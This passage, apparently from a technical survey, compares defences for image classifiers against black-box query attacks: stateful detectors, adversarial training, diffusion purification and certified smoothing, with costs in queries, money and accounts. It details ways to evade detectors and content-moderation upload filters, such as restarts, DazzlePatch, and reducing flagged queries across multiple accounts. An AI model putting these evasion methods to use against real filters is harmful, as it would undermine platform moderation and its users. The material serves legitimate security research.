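Wang and colleagues tested seven ordinary attacks against AdvQDet on five image datasets. None succeeded, and AdvQDet detected them after 2.66 queries on average. The six attacks adapted with OARS also had a 0% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and AdvQDet detected them after about 3 queries. Ali and colleagues confirmed this for Square, where AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of the queries. If the detector flags every query from the fourth onwards, the attacker never finds a distance between queries that avoids detection.

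In a further test, the attacker knew every detail of the detector and optimised the image against it directly. The similarity scores fell slightly but still crossed the threshold within the first 5 queries.

AdvQDet's weakness is false alarms. It looks for pictures of the same thing, but some legitimate pictures of different things look very similar. Ali and colleagues measured how often a German traffic sign collided with a sign of another class. At the threshold Wang and colleagues had used for these signs, the rate was 0.5% for stop signs, 31.8% for 30 km/h signs and 72.6% for 80 km/h signs. This is worse than a refusal, because the service returns the answer it gave for the other sign. A user who sends an 80 km/h sign may be told that it shows a different speed limit, even with no attacker involved.

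### Judging a sequence of queries

Because single comparisons are unreliable, other detectors look for the pattern that an attack leaves over many queries. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, links each new query to the most similar earlier one. Among ordinary queries, 84% had no links. An attack produces a cluster of queries around the current image, then another around the next one, and so on. QPA scores how suspicious each group of linked queries looks, and a neural network trained on the shapes of such groups makes the final decision.

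OARS keeps each query just different enough from the others to avoid a collision, but they are still far more alike than unrelated photographs. In one NES attack on ImageNet, every query stayed below the limit for single comparisons, yet QPA's score for the group kept rising. The attacker beat Blacklight after 3,075 queries and PIHA after 2,839, but got stuck against QPA after 614. Across four sets of images, attacks with OARS succeeded on an average of 4.08% of images against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

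QPA also raises fewer false alarms when legitimate queries resemble one another. When Li, Zhang and colleagues treated every frame of 100 videos as a query, the false positive rate was 0.23% for QPA, 23.66% for PIHA and 31.68% for Blacklight. Blacklight's developers had measured a rate of 1.74% without exact duplicates.

QPA, however, has to wait for a pattern, so it judges only groups of more than 15 queries and took about 20 queries to detect an attack. On CIFAR-10, Square with OARS still succeeded on 20% of images and QEBA on 18%, because these attacks finished within ten queries on some images.

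QPA did worse when Ali and colleagues tested it with an ℓ∞ budget. Square succeeded on only 1% of ImageNet images with an ℓ2 budget, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, ordinary Square succeeded on 32.5% and a version that changes many squares at once on 59.5%. QPA flagged 98% of the ordinary attack's queries, so most of that attack's successes must have come from the few queries QPA missed, presumably before the group of queries was large enough to judge.

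Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how queries change instead of how similar they are. Their detector takes the difference between each query and the next, $\delta_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$, and computes the cosine between successive differences:

$$c_t = \frac{\langle \delta_t, \delta_{t+1} \rangle}{\|\delta_t\|_2\, \|\delta_{t+1}\|_2}.$$

A classifier then decides from a histogram of these values whether an attack is under way.

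The supplement to *Mind the Gap* explains the method using the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where independent random directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose an attacker sends $x+u_1$, $x+u_2$ and $x+u_3$, with independent noise of equal size. The differences between consecutive queries are $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$. They share only $u_2$, with opposite signs, so the cosine of the angle between them is very close to −0.5. If the attacker sends noise in mirrored pairs, as NES does, the same calculation gives about −0.71. Unrelated photographs should give widely scattered values, since they are much less random than noise.

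Ali and colleagues list this detector among those against which OARS, a sophisticated adaptive attack, had a reported success rate of 0%. They then ran Square Attack against it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the detector's history already filled with 256 queries and a limit of 8,000 queries per image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Square succeeded on 99.8% of images, and the detector flagged 0.7% of its queries. With a budget of 0.01, Square still succeeded on 63.8%, and nearly all of those images also satisfied the limit on visible change that Park and colleagues had used. Square is a simpler attack than OARS, but it may have succeeded because the detector's classifier recognises the patterns of particular attacks and Square's looked different.

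### Adding the scores to the evidence

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to distinguish attacks from harmless series of similar pictures. In stills from a fixed camera, the probability of "cat" might be 0.80, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79. During an attack, the probability drifts because each query builds on the answers to earlier ones.

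Their detector works in two phases. The first collects sequences of similar queries, using a version of Blacklight's comparison with coarser and partly random rounding. The second applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones:

$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat{\rho}_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the series, $\hat{\rho}_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ is unlikely in a series without such dependence, so the service treats a sequence that produces one as an attack.

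In one test, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences on each of two sets of images and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included camera stills. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but flagged about two-thirds of the harmless sequences too. For a mixed stream of queries, Lee and colleagues report that their detector had a false positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is hard to compare with other work because the paper defines the rate in one place as a share of the harmless queries and in another as a share of the flagged ones.

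The evidence on adaptive attackers is thin. Lee and colleagues tested OARS with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on only 20 images from each dataset, and only against the first phase of the new detector. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with 20 attempts the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. A bigger problem is that both attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 98% and 82%. Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks were evidently weaker, so their failure against the new detector is little evidence that it resists adaptive attackers.

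The service raises an alarm only if a sequence fails both phases, so an attacker needs to get past only one. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who lets the queries look similar and tries to hide the drift in the scores. The detector also needs at least 15 similar queries before it can judge a sequence, and it took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so like QPA it would miss the shortest attacks.

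### New surroundings and fresh starts

Ali and colleagues argue that the detectors built to resist OARS share some weaknesses that their developers' tests missed. They tested AdvQDet, QPA and the detector from *Mind the Gap*, and say that the developers of all three reported 0% success for OARS, though QPA's developers reported up to 20%.

Attackers can wait for these detectors to clear their stored queries, a weakness Blacklight shares. QPA clears its history every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attack would then take 333 days on average, but as with Blacklight, the long wait comes from attacks that need many queries. Square needed an average of 108 queries against an undefended ImageNet network in Wang and colleagues' tests. At about 18 queries a day, an attack of that length would take six days.

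An attacker can also stop when detected and restart later with different random choices. None of the three detectors' developers had tested this. Against QPA, four restarts raised the success rate of the ordinary Square attack from 32.5% to 41.5%, and of the version with many squares from 59.5% to 67.5%.

AdvQDet detects attacks too quickly for restarts alone to help much. Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, a more thorough form of query blinding. The attacker optimises only the centre of the image and changes the surroundings with each query. After the last query, the attacker restores the original surroundings, so the finished image differs from the original only within the perturbation budget. Sometimes the classifier recognises the complete image correctly again, and the attack fails.

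The table gives success rates against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet images. Each run allows 700 queries, and later rows include the successes of earlier ones. The last column is for a service that also randomly crops and resizes each incoming image.

| ℓ∞ budget in the latest runs | Total runs | Square, many squares | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
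| 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 0.05, a single run beats AdvQDet on about a fifth of images, so the reported 0% was too optimistic. But AdvQDet remains the strongest of the three detectors. The 75.5% result comes from using up to 15,400 queries per image, 22 separate histories and almost twice the usual perturbation budget. If the service cleared its history once a day, the attack would take three weeks.

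DazzlePatch's success rate against QPA was similar to or higher than the table shows for AdvQDet, at 34.5% in one run and 87.5% after 15 runs with rising budgets. Square with many squares was more successful against QPA, reaching 96.0%, but QPA flagged 10–20% of its queries, compared with less than 4% of DazzlePatch's.

Random cropping helps because it removes part of the changing surroundings, which makes the remaining images more alike. In the first run, it raised the share of queries that AdvQDet flagged from 41% to 56%. Ali and colleagues report that cropping reduces attack success by "up to 26.5%", by which they mean percentage points. The rate fell from 75.5% to 49.0%, a relative reduction of about 35%. In a single run at the usual budget, cropping lowered the success rate by only 10 points, but this nearly halved it.

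The attacker can recover part of this loss with more queries. When Ali and colleagues raised the limit from 700 queries to 5,000 and retuned the attack for cropping, success in one run rose only from 11% to 17%, which is a useful result for the defender.

Lee and colleagues anticipated an attacker who keeps the important part of a picture and changes the rest. The similarity that they want to measure is the smallest distance between any patch of one image and any patch of the other:

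$$D(x,y) = \min_{x' \in S_x,\; y' \in S_y} d(x', y'),$$

where $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sets of patches and $d$ is the distance between two of them. An unchanged patch then counts as a match whatever surrounds it. Checking every pair would take far too long, so their detector compares a random sample, as Blacklight does. They also showed that an attacker can exploit such shortcuts. A few changed pixels, spread over the image, can alter almost every piece that Blacklight hashes while the image as a whole stays nearly the same. With this trick Boundary Attack got past Blacklight without first having to probe its limits, as OARS does. Whether their own detector would stop DazzlePatch is an open question.

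### Attacks with a guaranteed success rate

Most attackers look for one image that fools the classifier. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a whole region of them. The attacker seeks a centre $x'$ such that an image drawn at random around it fools the classifier with at least a chosen probability $p$:

$$P_{\hat{x} \sim \varphi(x')}\big[f(\hat{x}) \neq y\big] \geq p,$$

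where $\varphi(x')$ is the distribution of the random images. The attacker estimates this probability from a batch of noisy queries and uses a statistical lower bound. Afterwards the attacker can draw new images that the service has never seen, and the bound applies to them without any further queries.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because $p$ was 10% in most of the tests. At that rate, nine in ten new images might fail, and it would take 22 to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

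The attack gets past Blacklight because every query contains strong fresh noise. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged none of the attack's queries, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 1.4% with an average of 148 queries per image. This fits Hooda and colleagues' finding that Blacklight detects little on ImageNet once the noise exceeds 0.01.

The attacker in these tests tried to keep the change small but had no fixed perturbation budget. The average change had an ℓ2 norm of 13.7, compared with the usual budget of 5 for photographs, and the noise alone accounts for about 9.7. The success rate therefore can't be compared directly with those of attacks that must stay within that budget. Blacklight was the only history-based detector in the tests, and a detector such as AdvQDet, which is much less sensitive to noise, might recognise these queries as copies of one picture.

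## Adversarial training and purification

The add-on defences described so far mostly leave the classifier unchanged. They make adversarial examples harder to find without eliminating them. Adversarial training changes the classifier by moving the class boundary away from the images, so that fewer adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. Purification keeps the classifier but uses a generative model to rebuild each image before classifying it, which should remove whatever the attacker added.

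### The training objective

In ordinary training, the network learns to classify each training image correctly. In adversarial training, it learns to classify the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\delta$ for the change to the image, and $\ell$ for the training loss, which is high when the true class gets a low probability. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, so for each batch of images the developer runs a short white-box attack of a few gradient steps, then updates the network to classify the attacked images correctly. With $K$ attack steps, each update takes $K+1$ gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes several times as long, but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

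Suppose an ordinary network classifies a photograph with a margin of 5, and changes within the budget can lower that margin by 12. After adversarial training the margin might be only 2, but if changes within the budget can lower it by at most 1.5, none of them produces an adversarial example. The smaller margins may also explain why these networks make more mistakes on clean images.

### Thirteen attacks on robust models

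*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, nine transfer-based and four query-based, on adversarially trained ImageNet models. The ℓ∞ budget was 4 brightness levels out of 255, less than a third of the 12.75 levels common in tests of add-on defences, so the results aren't comparable with most of the earlier tables.

LGV was the most successful transfer attack on the ordinary network. The attacker trains a surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way and attacks them together. In BASES, the attacker builds an image that fools a weighted mix of ten surrogates, sends it to the target and adjusts the weights according to the answer, using only a few queries. In TREMBA, the attacker trains a generator on surrogates to turn short codes into perturbations, then uses queries to search for a code whose perturbation fools the target.

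The table gives success rates with ordinary surrogates. Swin-L, a large transformer, is among the most robust models in the study.

| Attack | Queries per image | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 1 | 90.1% | 1.3% or 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | about 20 | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | about 4,000 | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip, labels only | 1,000 | 40% at most | 4.3% | 1.7% |
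| Square | 1,000 | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

The paper lists BASES at 2,000 "model calls", but those are calculations on the attacker's own surrogates. It also gives two figures for LGV against the robust ResNet-50. Its headline result for LGV, a fall from 87.39% to 2.17% against a model trained by a 2020 method, compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a smaller, robust ResNet-18. The table's comparison of two ResNet-50s is fairer and shows much the same drop.

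Square's 79% success rate is less certain. One passage gives it for the undefended network, but another seems to give it for a budget of 16 levels and twice as many queries.

Square was the most successful attack against every robust model when the surrogates were ordinary models. Its success rate ranged from 20.6% on the robust ResNet-18 down to 8.6–8.9% on the four strongest networks. Those four come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which combined adversarial training with pre-training on larger datasets, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. Network size made almost no difference to Square's success rate among these four.

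More computation did little to help the attackers. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the attacks' budgets against the robust ResNet-50, the success rate of BASES went from 2.8% to 2.6% and that of TREMBA from 3.6% to 5.2%. For BASES, the extra budget went into calculations on the surrogates, so this test doesn't show what more queries would do. A larger perturbation budget mattered more. TREMBA's success rate rose to 9.5% at 8 levels and 32.7% at 16, and the common budget of 12.75 lies between the two.

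These networks still have many adversarial examples that the query attacks missed. AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks plus Square, succeeded on 43.8% of images against the robust ResNet-50 and 26.0% against Swin-L. Adversarial training therefore protects against query attackers both because some images no longer have an adversarial example that anyone can find and because 1,000 queries are too few to find one for others.

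There seem to be no newer Square results for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses Swin-L and its relatives, along with 17 other robust models, and tests them with white-box attacks and AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Square, normally with 5,000 queries, and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Swin-L's accuracy under that version of Square at 4 levels is therefore at least 59.6%, its accuracy under AutoAttack.

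### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also download robust models. When Djilani and colleagues used them as surrogates, the attack success rate against robust targets rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. The table shows success rates with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones. MI-FGSM is a simple transfer attack that follows the surrogate's gradient, and GHOST randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections to imitate a group of models.

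| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% |
| GHOST | 49.4% → 18.0% | 1.1% → 14.2% | 0.5% → 8.2% |
| LGV | 87.4% → 81.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 1.6% |
| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% → 67.5% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 1.3% → 4.4% |

BASES's rise from 1.26% to 12.55% against Swin-L is close to a best case for the attacker, because one of the added surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of the same network that Liu and colleagues had trained in a similar way. But this shared origin can't fully explain the rise, since BASES gained almost as much against the ResNet-18, which another group had trained, and MI-FGSM reached 8.9% on Swin-L with a surrogate of a different design from a different group.

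With a robust surrogate, BASES fooled Swin-L more often with about 20 queries than Square did with 1,000, and MI-FGSM matched Square with a single query. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can send two images, one built on a robust surrogate and one on a non-robust surrogate.

Robust models seem to share weaknesses with each other more than with ordinary models. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust targets align more closely with those of robust surrogates, even between very different designs. LGV gained little because its extra training ruins the surrogate's robustness. All ten LGV copies they checked had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while GHOST's variants averaged 51.5%.

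Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also make a model more vulnerable to black-box attacks. One target combined them to improve accuracy on clean images. It withstood AutoAttack as well as Swin-L did, but BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded against it on 4.8% of images, almost four times the rate against Swin-L.

### Comparison with noise and false scores

Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack under the same conditions on networks with adversarial training, input noise, or AAA, their own defence, which falsifies the network's scores. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on images each network had classified correctly, calculated from their reported accuracies. The ℓ∞ budget is 4 levels for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10.

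| Images and defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Success, 100 queries | Success, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: none | – | 32% | 88% |
| Input noise | 1.8 | 22% | 33% |
| AAA-linear | 0 | 18% | 19% |
| Adversarial training | 10.8 | 11% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10: none | – | 58% | almost 100% |
| Input noise | 3.7 | 33% | 46% |
| AAA-linear | 0 | 14% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 7.8 | 10% | 23% |

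Within 100 queries, adversarial training stopped more attacks than either add-on defence. AAA-linear looks better at 2,500 queries only because this attacker didn't search for higher displayed losses, a strategy that greatly weakens AAA-linear. Adversarial training doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't give attackers a false signal.

The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network classified 59.2% of all images correctly after 100 queries, compared with 63.1% for AAA-linear, because its accuracy before the attack was 11 points lower. Compared with no defence, it gained 7 points on attacked images and lost 11 on all others. Against attackers with 100 queries, it would therefore increase the total number of correct answers only if more than about 60% of the images came from attackers. A service may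 still prefer it if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

The two kinds of defence can also work together. Adding AAA-linear to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy after 2,500 queries from 67.4% to 80.1%, again under the ordinary attack.

Adversarial training protects best against the type of change used in training. The same network, trained for ℓ∞ changes of 8 levels, kept only 25.2% accuracy after 2,500 queries with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. That budget is large, since shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. But *ADBM* (2024), a paper on purification, reports a similar weakness with an ℓ2 budget of 1, where one adversarially trained network kept 29.0% accuracy, compared with 70.7% under a white-box ℓ∞ attack.

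Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training also made networks worse at handling most natural changes in the images, such as new viewpoints or artistic styles.

### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses such a model to clean incoming images. The service first mixes the image $\hat{x}$ with random noise $u$:

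$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;u.$$

The setting $t^*$, between 0 and 1, determines how much noise to add, and $\alpha$ falls as $t^*$ rises. The diffusion model then works back from $t^*$ to 0 in steps of length $h$:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x_t + 2\,s(x_t,t)\big]\,h + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;u_t.$$

Here $s$ is a neural network's estimate of how to change the noisy image to make it more like a real one, $\beta(t)$ sets the strength of the step, and $u_t$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The service passes the final image to an ordinary classifier. Purification can be added without retraining the classifier, but it requires a diffusion model trained on suitable images.

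For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.15 and $h$ to 0.001, which gives 150 steps. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.79, and the added noise has a standard deviation equivalent to about 66 brightness levels in the original picture. This noise is much larger than an attacker's change of 4 levels, but large shapes remain visible and guide the reconstruction.

Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise increases. In *ADBM*'s tests on CIFAR-10, raising the noise setting from 100 to 150 increased accuracy under white-box attack from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

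### Query attacks on purified images

Nie and colleagues tested Square Attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4 levels. Accuracy under attack was 9.25% without purification and 62.88% with it. The purified system had 67.79% clean accuracy, so the attack succeeded on about 7% of the images that the system classified correctly before the attack. The robust ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack* had a higher attack success rate, 16%, at the same perturbation budget. The comparison is only rough because Nie and colleagues don't state their query budget.

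*ADBM* compares the two approaches on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, using the same ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels and the same 5,000 search steps per attack for both. The ADBM defence is a version of DiffPure whose diffusion model was trained further on adversarial images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under Square | Under RayS, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 95.6% | 67.2% | 75.2% |
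| DiffPure | 93.9% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| ADBM | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.2% |

Purification appears to stop query attacks almost completely, but the attackers didn't know about it. The results may also depend on how the test counts chance errors. Purification is random, so even an image that the system classifies correctly 99.9% of the time has a more than 99% chance of being misclassified at least once in 5,000 attempts. Accuracy could hardly have stayed above 92% if every such error had counted as a successful attack, so the test presumably classified the final image again. But an ordinary Square attack stops at the first error, and if that error happened by chance, the final image may be barely altered. An attacker who rechecked each apparent success, and continued if the error didn't recur, would probably do better.

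In white-box tests, adversarial training does better than purification. On CIFAR-10, *ADBM* reports 70.7% accuracy for the best adversarially trained network, 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure. The attacks on the purifiers were different, averaging 20 readings at each of 200 steps, but the results suggest that purified systems have more adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Purification would then do better against query attackers because it makes those examples hard to find, as other random defences do.

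Early white-box tests also overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Nie and colleagues measured about 71% accuracy on the same type of CIFAR-10 network, using approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether that method was the strongest available, and *ADBM* measured 42.2% using the full gradient. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, also concludes that attackers can break such defences by working back through the whole denoising process.

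There seem to be no published tests of a diffusion purifier against a query attack that averages repeated readings, so it is unclear how far the figures above would fall. Averaging would suit an attacker with thousands of queries better than one with 100.

Computing time may be one reason for the gap. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one successful white-box attack on a diffusion purifier that took two days on two high-end graphics processors. It also notes that random variation in the output makes the results harder to interpret.

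The computation slows the service down too. In Nie and colleagues' tests, classifying one ImageNet picture took 0.06 seconds without purification and 17 seconds with it, about 276 times as long. At that speed, 100 queries sent one after another would take nearly half an hour. Later versions are much faster. *ADBM* uses five denoising steps, and on CIFAR-10 it was almost as robust with only one. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, five steps with Nie and colleagues' model would still take about ten times as long as classification alone.

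A purifier may also work poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 89.45% on CIFAR-10 but 69.0% when the same purifier was applied to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Some of that drop is probably because classifiers make more mistakes with 100 classes than with ten.

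### Certified smoothing

Attack tests can't prove that a network has no adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, comes with a proof for some images. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies vote for the winning class, with $p$ above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

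can alter the winner. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this result in 2019. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58.

The guarantee holds however many queries the attacker sends and whatever the attacker knows, because no change within that distance alters the winning class. But it covers only small changes. An ℓ2 norm of 0.58, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, changes each colour value by less than half a brightness level. The 4-level budget in *RobustBlack* allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of about 6, ten times as large. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the winning class is correct.

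The service can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates $p$ from a sample. Certifying an answer usually takes many thousands of copies and still leaves a small chance of error. Ordinary answers would use far fewer copies, and the proof doesn't rule out chance errors in those votes, so an attacker can still succeed by resubmitting an image.

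## What the defences are worth in a deployed service

Most of these defences make attacks longer but not impossible. How much this helps a real service depends on how much money, time or how many accounts the attacker loses with each query, and on how much trouble the defence causes for everyone else.

### The price of an attack

In 2023, image-recognition services such as those of Clarifai, Google and Microsoft typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. The table shows what some of the query counts from earlier sections would cost at $1.50 per 1,000. OARS is the strategy of using refusals to learn how far apart queries must be.

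| Attack | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Square, undefended ResNet-50 | 74 | 11 cents |
| Square with OARS against Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 218 | 33 cents |
| NES with OARS against Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 1,540 | $2.31 |
| DazzlePatch against AdvQDet, all 22 runs | up to 15,400 | $23 |
| HopSkipJump with OARS against Blacklight, ImageNet | 27,620 | $41 |
| Collecting labels to train a surrogate | about 400,000 | $600 |

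Prices may have changed since 2023, but even at ten times this rate the 218-query attack would cost only $3.27. Feng and colleagues also estimated how much the detector adds to the cost. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 1,500 with Blacklight, which adds less than a dollar. The largest increase they found was about $18 per adversarial example, for a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet.

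These figures count only the queries used in successful attacks. HopSkipJump succeeded on half of the ImageNet images, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. If every failure used the full limit, each success would require about 127,600 queries in total, or $191. For Square on CIFAR-10, which succeeded on 93% of images, the same calculation gives about $12 per success instead of 33 cents. An attacker can reduce these costs by giving up early on difficult images.

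Costs like these would deter an attacker who needs thousands of altered images and earns little from each, but they would hardly matter to an attacker who needs only one.

### When a query can cost an account

Customers of an image-recognition service pay for every answer, whatever it is. An upload filter works differently. Posting a holiday photo is free, but a user whose pictures the filter keeps blocking may lose the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries separately. A query is flagged if the classifier puts it in the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as "nudity". The cost of an attack is then

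$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much higher extra cost of a flagged one.

The table gives the median number of queries that label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 needed to bring the median change to the image down to an ℓ2 norm of 10 or an ℓ∞ norm of 8 brightness levels. In these experiments, the original class counts as the flagged one.

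| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, because these attacks keep testing which side of the class boundary an image lies on. Score-based attacks have an even larger share of their queries flagged. Square Attack starts from the original image and stops at the first wrong label, so every query except the last is flagged. If a platform closed accounts after seven flagged uploads, a 74-query attack would need 11 accounts. Security filters also may not return the scores these attacks need.

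Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by using a search that makes more queries in total. If an attacker wants to locate the boundary between a misclassified image and the original to within a thousandth of the distance, binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. Starting from the misclassified image and moving towards the original in steps of a thousandth until a query is flagged takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one of them is flagged. Taking coarse steps first and then fine ones needs at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where each flagged query is a broken egg.

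With single-stage searches, RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach 8 brightness levels, depending on the task, less than half as many as the original attack. A version with coarse and fine steps cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and also made slightly fewer unflagged ones. The trade was poor for HopSkipJump, whose modified version avoided about 340 flagged queries on ImageNet but added more than a million unflagged ones, or roughly 3,300 for each flagged query avoided.

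Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. The modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32 brightness levels, while the original needed 172. The modified version made more queries in total, 311 compared with 225. Facebook's rules at the time imposed a one-day posting restriction after seven violations, so an attacker would need about 12 accounts with the modified version instead of 25. The detector was harder to fool than the researchers' own models, probably because it accepted only ordinary 8-bit images, which rules out very fine steps. A change of 32 levels is also noticeable, and is two and a half times the usual budget of 12.75. An attacker limited to 100 queries in total would have done worse.

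Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that counting only flagged queries can also mislead, because it leaves out the accounts needed for unflagged ones. The social network X allows an account 2,400 posts a day and, by their estimate, suspends it after 5 to 10 violations. A modified HopSkipJump attack that makes 100 flagged queries may also make a million unflagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, while the unflagged ones would fill the daily limits of about 400 accounts.

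Salmani and colleagues let the attacker choose how much more heavily to count a flagged query than an unflagged one. If a flagged query counts nine times as much, the search tests a point a tenth of the way from the misclassified image to the original, instead of halfway. To estimate a gradient, the attacker makes noisy copies of a point slightly further inside the wrong class, so that fewer are flagged, and gives the flagged answers more weight in the average. In some settings this reduced the weighted query total or the size of the change to the image by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks.

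### Bans, refusals and rate limits

Banning users deters attackers only if new accounts are hard to get. Feng and colleagues beat the 2019 detector with 2 to 21 accounts per attack, and they consider the cost of extra accounts minimal. A service can raise that cost by asking for a phone number or a payment card. At $2 per account, for example, the original RayS attack on the nudity detector would cost $50 in accounts, while its 225 queries would cost 34 cents at the usual price.

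Extra accounts don't help an attacker against Blacklight and PIHA, which keep one store of past queries for all users. But these detectors only refuse the query, so an attacker can keep testing their limits with little penalty. None of the four detectors that Feng and colleagues tested combined a shared store with bans. Combining the two would make the OARS attack harder to carry out, since the attacker has to provoke refusals to learn from them.

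But a false alarm would then count against a legitimate user. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. If the service banned users only after ten alarms, it would spare nearly all of these users. It could still ban someone who uploads the frames of a video, because similar pictures trigger many false alarms at once.

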